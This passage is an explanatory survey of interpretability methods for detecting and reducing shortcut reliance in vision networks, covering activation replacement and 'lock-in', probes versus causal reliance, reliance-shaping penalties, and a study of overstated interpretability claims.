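Shortcut testing requires training a whole family of networks. Wang and Lu instead intervened on the activations of a single finished network. They used pairs of images with and without a cue, such as the same bird on water and on land, and kept a pair only if removing the cue lowered the score of the network's original answer by at least 0.5. For each pair, they did the following:

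1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at every layer.
2. Choose one layer. In the run with the original image, replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image, and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the new score.
4. Start again from the original activations and repeat the replacement at every other layer.

Let z(x) be the score for the original image, z(x′) the score for the cue-free image, and z_l the score after a replacement at layer l. The *withdrawability* of the cue at that layer is:

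W_l = (z(x) − z_l) / (z(x) − z(x′))

A value of 1 means that the replacement had the same effect as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means that it had no effect. Wang and Lu also measured *locality*, the share of the total difference between the two runs' activations that lies at the cue's location. In this made-up example, the score is 6.0 with the cue and 2.0 without it:

| Layer | Locality | Score after replacement | Withdrawability |
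|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 5.6 | 0.10 |

At layer 6, more than half of the difference has spread beyond the cue's location, but a local replacement still undoes most of the effect. At layer 10, a local replacement undoes almost none of the effect. Wang and Lu call this stage *lock-in* and say it begins when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for at least three layers in a row.

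Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of pairs, depending on the dataset and network. It typically began about 60% of the way through the network, and locality usually fell first. Replacing the background's activations with those from another background of the same type did not produce this pattern, and neither did replacing random areas of the same size. Replacing a wider area delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it.

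A standard vision transformer classifies the image from a separate summary token, which the replacement does not change, so replacing the image tokens after the last block cannot affect the output. Some loss of control is therefore inevitable, but control disappears much earlier than the last block. The result for ResNet-50 is more surprising, because the network averages its final activations over the whole picture, and most of a Waterbirds picture is background. A withdrawability below 0.2 at the last layer would mean that most of the background's effect had moved into the few areas covered almost entirely by the bird. This is possible, since each late activation depends on a large part of the image, but it is worth checking independently.

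In every pair that Wang and Lu kept, editing the image had already shown that the network used the cue. Yet replacing activations only at a late layer would have made most of these networks seem to ignore it. A null result at one layer therefore shows only that the chosen activations no longer control the output. To conclude that a network doesn't rely on a cue, researchers also need to test earlier layers or edit the image.

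### One cue, two networks

A network trained without a shortcut may still represent the cue. In the ICML workshop paper *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) used an automatic method to find visual concepts in a network that had learned a shortcut. They then looked for the same concepts in a network trained on data without the bias.

In the second network, the concepts were still distinct and still appeared in coherent image regions, but they helped predict the label only when the researchers restored the biased mix of images. A probe would therefore have found the cue in both networks, although only one had learned the shortcut. Weakening the relevant image regions changed how much the predictions relied on the cue, which is evidence a probe cannot provide.

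The concepts remained traceable through most layers, until the final stage, where the network merges information from different parts of the image. In Wang and Lu's experiments, replacing a cue at its original location usually stopped affecting the answer long before the end of the network. Together, these results suggest that a cue can remain detectable at its original location after activations there have stopped controlling the answer.

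### When cue and label always match

In the 100% version of Waterbirds, the labels cannot teach a network to prefer the bird. Fel and colleagues added the missing instruction by penalising reliance on the background during training:

Loss = task loss + λ × average of ν(z, v)²

Here z is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the direction in the activations that represents the background, and ν measures how much the output responds to changes along v. For example, suppose one activation is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for water and −1 for land. The output could be the sum of the two or twice the first. Both rules give the same score on every image where the bird matches its background, so the task loss on these images is the same for both. But only the sum responds to the background, so the penalty favours the second rule, which uses only the bird.

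With DINOv2, this *reliance shaping* raised worst-group accuracy to about the highest level the researchers considered achievable. DINOv2 must therefore have represented the bird separately enough for the penalty to select it. The researchers reached a similar ceiling on chest X-rays with a planted confound, where an automatic method had identified the spurious concepts. But the penalty works only if someone can supply the right direction. A probe trained on perfectly matched images might find the bird instead of the background, and penalising that direction would make the problem worse.

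Reliance shaping also shows that a network can stop using a cue without losing it. Fel and colleagues could still recover the penalised concept with a newly trained linear probe in most of the settings they tested. The original probe was less dependable, because training sometimes moved the concept to a different direction. If developers penalise reliance along a probe's direction and then use the same probe to check the result, they may miss a cue that has merely moved. Testing on images with swapped backgrounds would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on where the network stores the cue.

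### Interventions that mislead

Disabling one neuron may barely affect a network because other neurons carry the same information, as with the sentiment neuron that Leavitt and Morcos discuss. If two neurons detect water, researchers may have to disable both to discover that the network relies on it.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose bird type and background are each +1 or −1, and a layer has these two activations:

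h₁ = bird + background

h₂ = background

The output is h₁ − h₂, where h₁ is bird + background and h₂ is background, so it equals the bird type and the background never affects the answer. If researchers set h₂ to 0, the output becomes bird + background, which is 0 for every mismatched image. They might conclude that the network relies on the background, when it was using h₂ to cancel the background. Replacing both activations with those from the same bird on another background avoids this error, because the two changes cancel and the output stays the same.

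A direction in the activations may also carry several features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish, where the translator has to choose a gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that affects the choice could represent either profession or gender. Only a neuron for profession would be a sign of bias. Distinguishing the two requires sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs, just as distinguishing a neuron for water from one for waterbirds requires mismatched images.

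### Claims that go beyond the method

Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods by whether they produce claims that are falsifiable and reproducible and that predict new behaviour. Among these methods, *sparse autoencoders* break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Concept bottleneck models* must predict human-named concepts before they predict the label.

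| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. The grades are the researchers' own judgments, and a better experiment can raise them. For instance, the claim that the network encodes age predicts little. But Brown and colleagues could test the prediction that weakening this encoding would make the network fairer, and it failed for acne.

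Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, measured how often claims go further than the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers, mostly about language models, and placed each claim and its method on a ladder with three rungs:

1. **Association:** the feature and the behaviour occur together. Probes provide this kind of evidence.
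2. **Intervention:** changing the feature changes the behaviour on average. Replacing activations provides this kind of evidence.
3. **Counterfactual:** for this particular input, the output would have been different if the feature had been different.

Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) used language that could suggest a higher rung than the method supported. In 23 of these, the gap was two rungs, as when a paper used a probe and wrote that the network "encodes" a concept.

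The figure depends on how one reads words like "encodes" and "represents". Joshi and colleagues put them on the third rung, but many researchers use them to mean only that a probe can recover the feature, a claim that a probe fully supports. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. Language models did the scoring, and their ratings of the size of the gaps agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study therefore shows that readers could easily take many of these claims too strongly, but it doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.
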